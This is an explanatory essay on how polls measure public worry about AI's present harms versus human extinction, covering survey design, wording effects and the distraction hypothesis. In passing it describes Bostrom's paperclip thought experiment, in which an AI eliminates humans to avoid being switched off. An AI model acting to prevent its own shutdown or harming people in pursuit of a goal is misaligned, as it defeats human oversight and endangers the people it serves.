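# What worries the public more about AI: job loss and misinformation, or human extinction

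## Two claims about public worry, and how surveys measure it

Opinion polls about artificial intelligence (AI) cover two kinds of harm. Present harms are those AI already causes or that people widely expect soon, such as job loss, misinformation, bias and loss of privacy. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. More people usually report worry about present harms. In June 2025, the polling company YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 American adult citizens and found that 63% were very concerned about the spread of misleading video and audio deepfakes (fabricated recordings), while 16% were very concerned about AI "causing the end of the human race on earth". Another 27% were somewhat concerned about extinction, so it was not a fringe worry. The gap was similar in March 2026, when YouGov asked about technology in general and found that 84% were very or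 somewhat concerned about its effect on misinformation and 41% about a technology ending the human race.

Figures like these are relevant to two claims in the debate over AI. The first is that slow-building harms don't alarm people, so society may never get a warning that it acts on. The second, called the distraction hypothesis, is that attention to extinction risk makes people less concerned about present harms.

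### Slow harms and the missing alarm

According to one argument, slow harms go unheeded because they build up in small steps, with no single alarming event. People and governments usually react to sudden events, such as a plane crash or a bank failure. When each step is only slightly worse than the last, people get used to it and judge the next one against this new normal. Worry never rises sharply, politicians feel no sudden pressure, and the damage keeps adding up. By the time the total is obvious, reversing it may be very expensive or impossible.

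Any link in this chain could fail. People might notice a trend even without a disaster to mark it. They might also notice and worry a good deal, only for their governments to ignore the warning. Polls can show whether people are worried, but not whether worry leads to action.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applied the idea of slow build-up to existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any other decline from which humanity's prospects could never recover. On what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive view, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips, which eliminates humans because they might switch it off. On the accumulative view, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event that a healthier society would have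 survived triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 shows what the small disruptions might be. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated content has made rational public argument almost impossible. Break-ins to household devices that first seemed isolated turn out to form a pattern. These are mostly the harms that pollsters list as alternatives to extinction, but on the accumulative view they can lead to it. Someone who tells YouGov they are very concerned about deepfakes but not about extinction may be worried about an early stage of the same process.

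Kasirzadeh also likens the process to a frog in slowly heating water. The comparison assumes that people, like the frog, don't notice what is happening, but the causal argument doesn't need that assumption. Small disruptions could add up to collapse even in a society that was anxious the whole time. Whether people are alarmed is therefore a separate question that needs its own evidence.

Some people who work with polls do suspect that only a shock will change the public mood. In a conversation that The Argument, an American magazine, published in June 2026, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI matter more to the public and worried that the answer "is a crisis". If that is right, a harm that never produces a crisis might never get the public's full attention. (Whether job loss is a slow harm at all is open to dispute, since a mass layoff is an event that people notice.)

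### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis became prominent in 2023 as a reaction to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The statement, released on 30 May, began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of computing's Turing Award, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

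The editors of the journal *Nature* answered in June with an editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a reply to the editorial, quotes them as comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. In a passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, the editors also argued that talk of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, which helps technology firms attract investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They added that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

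Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, were blunter in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (printed as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction"). They pointed to wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software, and accused corporate labs of steering regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". Bender repeated the accusation to the BBC in May 2026, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

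Most of this concerns regulators, investors and whose views get heard, which a poll of the general public can't settle. Surveys can test the narrower claim that ordinary people worry less about present harms once they have heard about the risk of extinction.

The usual explanation for why that would happen is the finite pool of worry, the idea that people can worry only so much, so a new worry displaces an old one. A writer in the magazine Undark applied the idea to resources too, arguing that "money and attention are finite", so stressing a speculative danger leaves less of both for concrete ones. The same writer thought the statement came close to admitting this by using the word "priority".

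The mechanism produces distraction only if total worry is more or less fixed and the worry that shrinks is about AI. Even with a fixed total, a person who reads about extinction by AI might think less about asteroids rather than about other AI risks. The same person might also become more suspicious of AI in general and worry more about deepfakes too.

Price asked why people should not care about both short-term and long-term risks, since regulators will have to deal with both, but accepted that limited time and money force some choices. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments to test whether such narratives distract people from those harms, and found no consistent evidence that they do.

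### What each claim predicts

If the claim about slow harms is right, polls should find low concern about harms such as gradual job loss, and concern should stay low as the harm grows. Under the distraction hypothesis, concern about present harms should fall when extinction is in the news, and people who have just read an extinction warning should report less concern about those harms than people who have not.

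A single poll can therefore be evidence against the claim about slow harms while providing almost no evidence against the distraction hypothesis. YouGov's 63% seems to contradict the idea that the public is unconcerned about slow harms, at least if the spread of deepfakes counts as one. But the figure might have been 70% if nobody had ever signed the extinction statement, and the poll can't rule that out. Testing for distraction requires a comparison over time or between randomly assigned groups.

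The two claims also partly conflict, because extinction warnings cannot reduce concern about present harms if people feel none. Anyone who holds both has to say that concern about present harms exists but is weak, or that the claims apply to different harms.

### Five things a survey can measure

Both claims treat worry, alarm and attention as roughly the same thing. Surveys can measure at least five separate quantities, and one person can rank the same two harms differently depending on which is measured. Dana, an invented respondent who works as a translator and is 45, will serve as an example.

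| Measure | Typical question | Dana on job loss from AI | Dana on extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged likelihood | How likely is it? | 80% | 3% |
| Judged severity | How bad would it be if it happened? | 6 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| Concern | How concerned are you about it? | Very concerned | Very concerned |
| Priority for action | Which should the government tackle first? | Second | First |
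| Salience | What are the biggest problems facing the country? | Names it third, after rent and health care | Does not mention it |

Dana's rankings are consistent because job loss is much more likely, but extinction would be much worse. Dana puts extinction first for government action because a translator can retrain, while extinction is permanent. Price defends a principle that would support this ordering: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Yet Dana doesn't think about extinction until a pollster brings it up.

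Polls report concern more often than any other measure, and it is the hardest to interpret. In two polls in April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". A respondent might answer "very concerned" because the outcome seems likely or because it would be terrible. Hoes and Gilardi ran into a related problem. In their first study, they asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They then decided that the question might be mixing likelihood with impact, so they asked about each separately in later studies.

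The second of YouGov's April 2023 polls shows that the share of people who think a threat is likely can differ from the share who are concerned about it. In that poll, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. For AI, the two figures were nearly equal, at 44% and 46%.

Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks among everything people care about. It can stay low while concern is high. The participants in The Argument's conversation gave the example of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it was unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly this would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the court did it. A poll in which most people say they are very concerned therefore refutes the claim about slow harms if "alarm"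 means concern, but is compatible with it if "alarm" means salience.

### Types of question

In a rating question, respondents rate their concern about each harm separately, so they can say they are very concerned about everything on the list without having to choose between items. In a typical example, Pew Research Center (2025) asked, "How concerned are you about each of the following for society?" and offered five answers from "extremely" to "not at all". Half of Americans were at least somewhat concerned even about people missing opportunities by being too reluctant to use AI, but only 21% were extremely or very concerned. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which answers the pollster counts as concern.

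Naming a danger can also raise the concern people report. Early in its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about the end of the human race without giving a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also worry that humanity will end. Concern about AI ending the human race was only three points higher than concern when no cause was given, a difference too small to mean much.

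A choice question makes respondents pick or rank harms against each other. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from September 2026, included both a rating question and a choice question. On the rating question, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The pollsters also asked which was more concerning, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose the humans while 33% chose the agents. A reporter could accurately take either "most people fear AI" or "only a third fear the machines most" from the same survey. Choice questions show which harm worries people more, but not how much each one worries them, so the 52% may be terrified of autonomous agents as well.

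An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words. This avoids suggesting answers, but someone then has to sort the responses into categories. When YouGov interviewed people in the UK about AI in 2026, one man predicted that increasingly sophisticated manipulation of social media and news would "all end in chaos". His answer could count as worry about misinformation or about social collapse. Because the interviews were about AI from the start, the answers show which AI worries come to mind first, but very little about how much people worry about AI compared with rent or health care.

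### Panels and margins of error

Most of these surveys use panels, which are standing pools of people who have agreed to answer questions. For a probability panel, the pollster invites people picked at random, for instance from a list of home addresses. Pew Research Center (2025) used a panel of this kind to survey 5,023 American adults in June 2025. People sign themselves up for an opt-in panel, such as YouGov's, usually for a reward, and the pollster then selects and weights respondents so that the sample resembles the population.

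Weighting corrects only for the characteristics the pollster includes. YouGov weighted its June 2025 poll by gender, age, race, education, voting and party, but not by use of AI. In the April 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If an online opt-in panel contains too many AI users, it may therefore overstate concern about extinction by an unknown amount.

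The margin of error describes how far a poll result is likely to be from the true figure because of chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of $n$ people and a result of $p$, the usual 95% margin is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 1.4 for 5,000 when opinion is evenly split. Weighting widens the margin, and YouGov reported about 4 points for its 1,112 respondents in June 2025. When two separate polls are compared, both have sampling error, so if each has a margin of 4 points, a change between them has to reach nearly 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The margin doesn't include errors from bad wording or an unrepresentative panel, and a larger sample doesn't correct them.

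## Polls that ask about each harm separately

In June 2025, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about various possible results of AI. Of those surveyed, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 50% about people becoming more dependent on technology, 49% about a loss of human creativity and drive, 46% about a decrease in face-to-face contact, and 16% about human extinction. The extinction figure rises to 43% if it includes people who were somewhat concerned, so a fair comparison with that 43% must include them for the other harms too.

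YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026, has both. It covers 15 harms in a list and extinction in a separate question. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total concerned | Not very or not at all concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of misleading deepfakes | 63 | 18 | 81 | 7 |
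| Erosion of personal privacy | 54 | 27 | 81 | 7 |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45 | 31 | 76 | 15 |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44 | 28 | 72 | 15 |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37 | 28 | 65 | 16 |
| End of the human race | 18 | 27 | 45 | 38 |

### How the gap depends on which answers count

The share of people who were very concerned about deepfakes was 45 points higher than the share who were very concerned about extinction. Including people who were "somewhat concerned" narrows the gap to 36 points, because more people gave that answer about extinction than about deepfakes. It widens the gap between job replacement and extinction, from 27 points to 31.

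Concern about extinction trails concern about deepfakes and job loss by a larger ratio when only "very concerned" answers are counted. About 3.5 times as many people were very concerned about deepfakes as about extinction, but only 1.8 times as many were at least somewhat concerned. For job loss, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.7. Writers can therefore make extinction look like a fringe worry by reporting the "very concerned" ratios, or like a mainstream one by reporting that 45% are concerned and leaving out the other harms.

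Counting people who are "somewhat concerned" doesn't always shrink the point gap between deepfakes and extinction either. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a March 2025 poll of 1,132 adult citizens, 58% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned about deepfakes, compared with 14% and 23% for extinction. Including the "somewhat concerned" group increased the lead for deepfakes from 44 points to 48.

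Extinction comes last by a wide margin. Societal bias, the lowest-rated of the 15 listed harms in 2026, was still 19 points ahead of extinction in the share of people very concerned and 20 points ahead in overall concern. YouGov asked each respondent about a random 10 of the 15 harms, so roughly 730 people rated each one, and the margin of error is nearly 5 points, compared with 3.8 for the full sample. Chance can't explain the gap with extinction, but the order of neighbouring harms is much less certain. A decline of human oversight in decision-making, at 57% very concerned, could easily be level with deepfakes.

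As the last column of the table shows, almost nobody is unconcerned about deepfakes. On extinction, people who are concerned only slightly outnumber those who aren't, and another 18% are not sure. People are therefore divided about extinction rather than all mildly worried.

The comparison is imperfect because YouGov asked about the listed harms and extinction in separate questions. It asked about "the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) resulting in the following" for the listed harms, and about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" for extinction. In the published questionnaire, the extinction question comes right after one on whether people trust military leaders or AI systems more with deadly force. That could have made some respondents more pessimistic about AI, in which case the true gap would be larger.

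The listed harms are also vaguer and milder than extinction. "The replacement of human jobs" could mean 1% of jobs or nearly all of them. Deepfakes are already spreading, so a respondent can worry about them without believing any forecast.

### Polls with other lists and scales

YouGov's other spring poll, *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), is weaker evidence about AI because its questions were about technology in general. YouGov surveyed 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March. On misinformation, 84% were concerned (63% very and 21% somewhat), almost the same as for AI and deepfakes a month later. On "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned (14% very and 26% somewhat, which don't add up to 41% because of rounding). Some of those respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

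In this poll, 30% were very concerned about technology's effect on "the job market", compared with 45% in the AI poll who were very concerned about AI and "the replacement of human jobs". One possible reason is that "replacement" names a harm and "the job market" is neutral. Another is that people think worse of AI than of technology as a whole, since 49% said technology had been good for society and only 29% said so of AI. Both the subject and the wording changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The share very concerned about jobs was 16 points higher than the share very concerned about extinction, compared with 27 points higher in the AI poll.

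On the same list, some 20% of respondents were very concerned about technology's effect on dating, compared with 14% about a technology ending humanity. Few people would say that harm to dating is worse than extinction. The answers make more sense if many respondents were rating how much of a problem something already is, or how likely it is to become one.

Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) has even higher figures for present harms. The polling firm interviewed 1,519 American adults from 3 to 8 September 2025 and published the results in May 2026. It found that 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in AI output, 82% about AI taking jobs from humans, 81% about bias in AI training and output, and 67% about people forming relationships with AI.

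The answer scale explains part of Verasight's high figures. Respondents could say they were "extremely", "very", "somewhat" or "not at all" concerned, or that they were unfamiliar with the topic. Three of the four substantive answers count as concern, compared with two of four in YouGov's polls. A person with a slight worry about misinformation can tell YouGov they are "not very concerned", but the nearest answer on Verasight's scale is "somewhat concerned". Counting only the top two answers lowers the misinformation figure from 86% to 58%. The phrase "misinformation in AI output" may also have made people think of chatbots getting facts wrong, which is a different problem from fabricated videos. The results include no figure for extinction, so they are evidence of widespread concern about present harms, but not that this concern exceeds concern about extinction.

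*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a smaller survey that did put these harms in one list. The website Clearer Thinking ran it in October 2025 with 403 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform. Participants read about 16 possible problems in random order and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and the elimination of jobs. Superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans in every kind of thinking, came 13th. Its description warned that such a system could end all life on earth if it went wrong.

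Because the items appeared in random order, extinction's place in the questionnaire doesn't explain its rating. Superintelligence ranked 13th out of 16, but the average ratings below the top three were close together, and many of the confidence intervals overlapped. It still averaged more than 2, the score for "somewhat concerned", as did every other item except the possible suffering of AI systems. The rating also isn't purely about extinction, because the description included one person using superintelligence to control the world.

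Misinformation also ranked first in a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults, reported in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025). Respondents rated their concern about eight outcomes on a seven-point scale, and nearly 40% were "extremely concerned" about realistic fakes influencing an election. Scams by AI-generated calls or messages came second. The survey didn't ask about extinction, and the closest item was robots becoming conscious.

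Whether misinformation worries people more than job loss is less settled than these rankings suggest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a different question, about the effect people expected AI to have over the next 10 years. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 58% expected a negative effect on employment and jobs, 51% on the accuracy of news and information online, and 69% on personal privacy and data security. The center used a probability panel of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, so the difference from the other polls might come from the sample as well as the question.

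### The country's jobs and one's own

Losing one's own job is the one present harm that worries fewer people than extinction does. In June 2025, 35% of American workers told YouGov they were concerned about AI costing them their job or reducing their hours, while 43% of adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. The order was the same in April 2026, at 36% and 45%. The shares who were very concerned were 14% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance.

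The two figures describe different groups, since retired and unemployed people answered only the extinction question. This probably makes the difference look smaller than it is. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. If younger people are still more concerned, workers are probably more concerned about extinction than adults as a whole.

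Worry and pessimism about jobs fade as the question gets closer to home. The April 2026 results from YouGov include four versions:

- 76% of adults were concerned about AI replacing human jobs.
- 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs in the United States.
- 41% of employed people expected it to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry.
- 36% of employed people were concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or salary cut.

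Other pollsters have found the same pattern. In a national poll by Quinnipiac University in April 2025, Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported in March that 70% thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities.

Workers can be right to worry more about jobs in general than about their own. Suppose everyone were sure that AI would eliminate one job in ten over the next few years. That would be a disaster for the country, but nine out of ten workers would keep their jobs. A worker who knew this, and had no reason to expect worse odds than anyone else, would be very concerned about jobs in general and might well answer "not very concerned" about their own.

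Workers also know more about their own work than about other people's. An electrician who has seen AI write software but not rewire a house has some reason to expect fewer jobs for programmers but not for electricians. In the April 2026 poll, pessimism dropped most between the question about the country as a whole and the question about the worker's own industry. The share who expected their industry to shrink and the share who feared for themselves differed by only 5 points. People who expect their industry to shrink may not feel especially safe themselves, although the polls don't show how much the two groups overlap.

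Overconfidence could still play a part. If most industries end up losing jobs, many of the 31% of employed people who expected AI to have no effect on jobs in their industry will have been wrong. Few people had personal experience to judge by, since only 2% of adults told YouGov they had already lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and 74% said this had not happened to them or anyone they knew. To test for overconfidence, researchers would need to follow workers over several years and compare what they expected with what happened.

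The size of the own-job figure also depends on who is in the sample. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 29% of adults were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, but another 30% were not working. Excluding them gives $29/(100-30)$, or about 41% of working people, which is somewhat higher than YouGov's 36% and not far below its 45% for extinction. Among people aged 30 to 49, few of whom were out of work, the figure was 44% even without this adjustment.

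The tendency to worry more about others than about oneself extends beyond jobs. In the survey Travis M. described, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

National job loss is a better comparison with extinction than losing one's own job, since the questions about national job loss and extinction both concern everybody. The question about a worker's own job would be better compared with one about how worried people are that AI will kill them. "Americans fear extinction more than unemployment" is therefore a misleading summary of the 43% and the 35%. The own-job figure is still useful because it shows that most of the worry about AI and jobs comes from people who don't expect to be out of work soon, which may affect how strongly they feel about it.

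### Whether the wording inflates concern about extinction

When YouGov first asked about AI ending the human race, in early April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics objected to the preceding questions, which asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether respondents would support a pause in some AI development. The question on the pause quoted a warning about "profound risks to society and humanity", which might well have made respondents more worried than usual.

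YouGov ran the question again from 7 to 11 April with 1,000 adult citizens, but changed the questions that came before it. The pollsters dropped the one about AI overtaking humans and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions. They first asked how likely humanity was to end within various periods, from any cause. They then asked how likely each of nine possible causes was, including AI, nuclear weapons and an asteroid. They did not ask the question about concern to the 10% of the sample who thought AI could not possibly end the human race.

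The result was 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, the same total of 46%. The smaller poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, so the original lead-up can't have made a large difference compared with the new one. But the new lead-up wasn't neutral. Removing the warning about AI should lower concern, while asking several questions in a row about the end of humanity could raise it. YouGov made both changes at once, so their effects might have cancelled out.

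The second poll also included an experiment on wording, but it concerned the pause rather than extinction. YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the question. Support for a six-month pause was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the warning from technology leaders, and 60% with the warning and a reply from critics. Chance alone could produce differences this small in groups of about 330 people.

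Neither test dealt with the ambiguity in the word "concerned", which can reflect how likely an outcome seems or how bad it would be. A critic of the poll predicted that some people would say they were very concerned just to express that human extinction would be terrible, which would raise the figure slightly. Both April 2023 polls used the same wording, so their similar results can't rule that out.

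Which harm rates higher depends on how people read the question. If Dana, the invented translator, answers according to severity, extinction rates higher. If Dana multiplies likelihood by severity, job loss rates much higher, at $0.8 \times 6 = 4.8$ compared with $0.03 \times 10 = 0.3$ for extinction.

The questions about present harms also contain the words "the possibility of", so they are ambiguous too. The ambiguity probably affects the extinction answers more, because extinction is the most severe harm on the list and many people think it unlikely. If the critic is right, a clearer question would lower the extinction figure more than the others and widen the gap. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that 45% of Americans are really worried about extinction, but it doesn't undermine the finding that more of them are worried about deepfakes.

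### Asking about likelihood and importance separately

An early survey avoided the ambiguity by asking two questions about each problem. In 2018, before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about 13 problems that AI might cause. Each respondent read short descriptions of five problems, estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people in the United States within 10 years, and then said how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully. The *Topline questionnaire* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, contains the wording and results.

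The survey had no question about the risk of AI extinction in this part, but it did have a catastrophe. Respondents read that some people worry about failures of AI systems in the military or in critical infrastructure that could kill at least 10% of all humans. Here is how that compares with three present harms, in percent:

| Problem | At least 60% likely to affect many Americans | Very important to manage |
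|---|---|---|
| Fake and harmful content online | 58 | 58 |
| Misuse of personal data | 56 | 64 |
| Job losses from automation | 48 | 54 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 37 | 53 |

People rated a catastrophic failure the least likely of the 13 problems, 21 points behind fake content and 11 points behind job losses. It also scored lowest on how important it was to manage, but only 5 points behind fake content and 1 or 2 points behind job losses. About 750 people rated each problem, so the gap with job losses on importance is well within the margin of error.

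The 37% comes from a question about whether the problem would "impact large numbers of people". A long power cut would fit that description, so the figure doesn't mean that more than a third of Americans expected AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Most of the 13 problems got similar importance ratings, between 53% and 64%, perhaps because respondents didn't have to choose between them. This could hide differences in which problems people would put first.

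Zhang and Dafoe did mention extinction in a later question. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could one day do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human, and to say how they expected such machines to affect humanity in the long run. About 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and 5% chose "extremely good". The first answer also covers very bad outcomes that people survive, so fewer than 12% may have expected extinction.

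## Polls that make people choose between harms

Extinction came far behind present harms when YouGov asked people to rate each one. When people have to choose between harms, though, the one with the lowest ratings is sometimes chosen most often. The polls in which catastrophe ranked above present harms mostly used choice questions.

### Why choosing can reverse the order

Suppose 100 people rate their concern about four harms and then say which one worries them most, with these invented results:

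| Harm | Very concerned | Worries them most |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 70 | 25 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 22 |
| Loss of privacy | 60 | 18 |
| Extinction | 35 | 35 |

Extinction comes last on the rating question and first on the choice question, although nobody has changed their mind. The 65 people who are not very concerned about extinction split their votes among three present harms, so no present harm gets more than 25. If all 65 worry about extinction least, it would lose 65 to 35 in a head-to-head choice against job loss, misinformation or privacy. A pollster who combined the three present harms into one option, such as "harms AI is causing today", would find that the same people chose it more often than extinction.

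A reversal can also happen without split votes, because people who give both harms the highest rating can't show which one worries them more. If 70 of the 100 are very concerned about job loss, and 60 of those 70 are also very concerned about extinction, job loss leads the ratings by 70 to 60. But if those 60 fear extinction more than job loss, and the other 40 fear job loss more, extinction wins a direct choice between the two by 60 to 40.

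How many people choose an option depends as much on the alternatives as on the option itself. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows this with policies instead of harms. It reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for regulation of advanced AI. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, but 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, although its description hardly changed. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, once the alternative was a data centre with safety rules. The first result therefore doesn't show that 63% of voters want a ban. Similarly, if extinction comes first in a poll, the result may depend a good deal on which harms it was compared with.

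### Surveys in which present harms came first

In the largest survey on this side, YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude AI models. Job loss worried 64% of them, "cognitive dependency" (losing the ability to think for oneself) 56%, and misinformation 52%. The survey did not ask people to choose between harms, though it is easy to mistake for one that did.

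Anthropic limited people to three picks from a list of 17 when it asked about their hopes for AI, but it set no limit on fears. Respondents went through 20 possible harms, flagged each one that personally concerned them, and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", which included every answer except the lowest.

Fewer people feared AI "going rogue" than feared its use for crime, surveillance or terrorism. Anthropic's text gives no percentage for this fear, but in a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, a rogue AI destroying civilisation ranks last, at 27%. If every other harm scored at least that much, respondents worried about more than six of the 20 harms on average. So the survey shows that more people worry about job loss than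 about rogue AI, but it doesn't show which worries people more when they fear both.

The 27% is well below the 45% of adults who told YouGov in April 2026 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Both polls drew respondents from YouGov's panel, so differences in the questions probably explain most of the gap. Someone reading Anthropic's list of 20 harms may select only the few that strike them first, whereas YouGov asked about extinction on its own and everyone had to answer. Anthropic's item also describes only one route to disaster, so a person who expects terrorists to use AI to make a deadly virus could tell YouGov they fear extinction but select terrorism from Anthropic's list.

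The margin of error for the whole sample was 0.6 points, so chance can't explain the order of the top three worries in Anthropic's poll. Job loss also came first in every state and in both main parties. People who used AI at work every day were less worried than people who didn't use it, but in both groups job loss (54% and 70%) ranked above dependency (46% and 62%).

An older and much smaller survey of students had the same top three. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, put an open-ended question to Harvard students that spring: "What are your biggest concerns about generative AI in the future?" They sorted the answers by hand:

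| Concern | Answers |
|---|---|
| Job loss | 44 |
| Overreliance | 17 |
| Misinformation | 16 |
| Bad actors or misuse | 13 |
| Inequality | 11 |
| Extinction | 9 |
| Bias | 3 |
| Miscellaneous | 21 |

Extinction accounts for 9 of the 134 answers to the open-ended question, or about 7%. Yet around 40% of the 273 students who gave valid responses agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. That is roughly 110 students, about 12 times the number who brought up extinction themselves, though the true ratio may be closer to six because only about half the students seem to have answered the open-ended question. Agreeing with a statement about extinction is easy and doesn't require having thought about it before.

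The categories are a little loose. Hirabayashi and colleagues' example of misuse is a worry about AI weaponry, which another reader might have counted as a fear of catastrophe. Even if every misuse answer were counted with extinction, the total would be 22, half the figure for job loss.

Harvard students aren't typical of the public, and about 45% of those surveyed worried that AI would harm their career plans, which may have made them think of jobs first. But computer science students were overrepresented, and students who had taken an AI class were more likely to agree with the extinction statement, which should have increased mentions of extinction. National polling from the period also fits the students' answers. When Axios and Morning Consult asked American adults an open-ended question in 2023, the leading answers were jobs, work, misinformation and privacy, according to the Benton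 Institute's *AI Regulation is Not a Priority for Americans*. AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed American polls from the same period, also judged that misinformation, automation and loss of privacy came to mind most readily, ahead of losing control of AI.

### Electricity prices and job loss

In a Politico poll from early 2026, Americans seemed to worry more about electricity, an even more ordinary concern, than about job loss. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reported that 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss "as AI improves".

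Respondents chose the main drawback of building data centres in the United States, not of AI improving, according to Politico's own account of the poll, *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026). From 16 to 19 January, the polling company Public First put the question to 2,093 adults. Someone terrified of losing their job to AI might still answer "electricity prices", because a nearby data centre would raise their bill whether or not it ran the software that replaced them. Jobs also count in favour of data centres, since supporters gave job creation as one of their main reasons for wanting one nearby.

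The youngest adults answered differently. Among those aged 18 to 24, 30% chose job losses, more than chose electricity prices or blackouts. They may have been thinking about AI in general rather than data centres. Roughly a quarter of all respondents either didn't know what a data centre was or misdescribed its main function, so it is unclear what people had in mind.

A summer poll published by Issues & Insights (2026), an American opinion site, supports the narrower reading. The pollsters asked respondents which effect of a large data centre near their community would concern them most. Higher electricity costs came first at 37%, followed by greater demand on the grid at 21%, so 58% chose an answer about electricity. Neither poll is evidence that Americans worry more about their electricity bills than about AI taking jobs.

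### Polls in which catastrophe came first

In October 2023, the AI Policy Institute and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, polled 1,105 people in California about goals for AI policy. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* gives the top three:

- Preventing catastrophic outcomes, including biological terrorism and cyberattacks, scored 71%.
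- Preventing AI from causing human extinction scored 61%.
- Requiring audits to make sure AI is safe before release scored 60%.

The institute wrongly describes the first of these as a top priority for 71% of Californians. The pollsters used MaxDiff, showing people two goals at a time in random combinations and asking which they preferred. A goal's score is the percentage of its appearances in which people chose it. Every win for one goal is a loss for another, so if all the goals appear equally often, their average score is 50%. A goal could score 71% even if people cared only slightly about it, as long as they cared less about the others.

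The method does rule out vote splitting among similar options as an explanation, though, because people choose between only two options at a time. In the invented example above, extinction topped the list with 35% but would have won only 35% of its pairs and finished last. In California, preventing extinction won 61% of its pairs, so people preferred it to the typical alternative that the pollsters offered.

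In the institute's national polling that year, preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" was also the top priority, and relatively few people prioritized job loss or bias.

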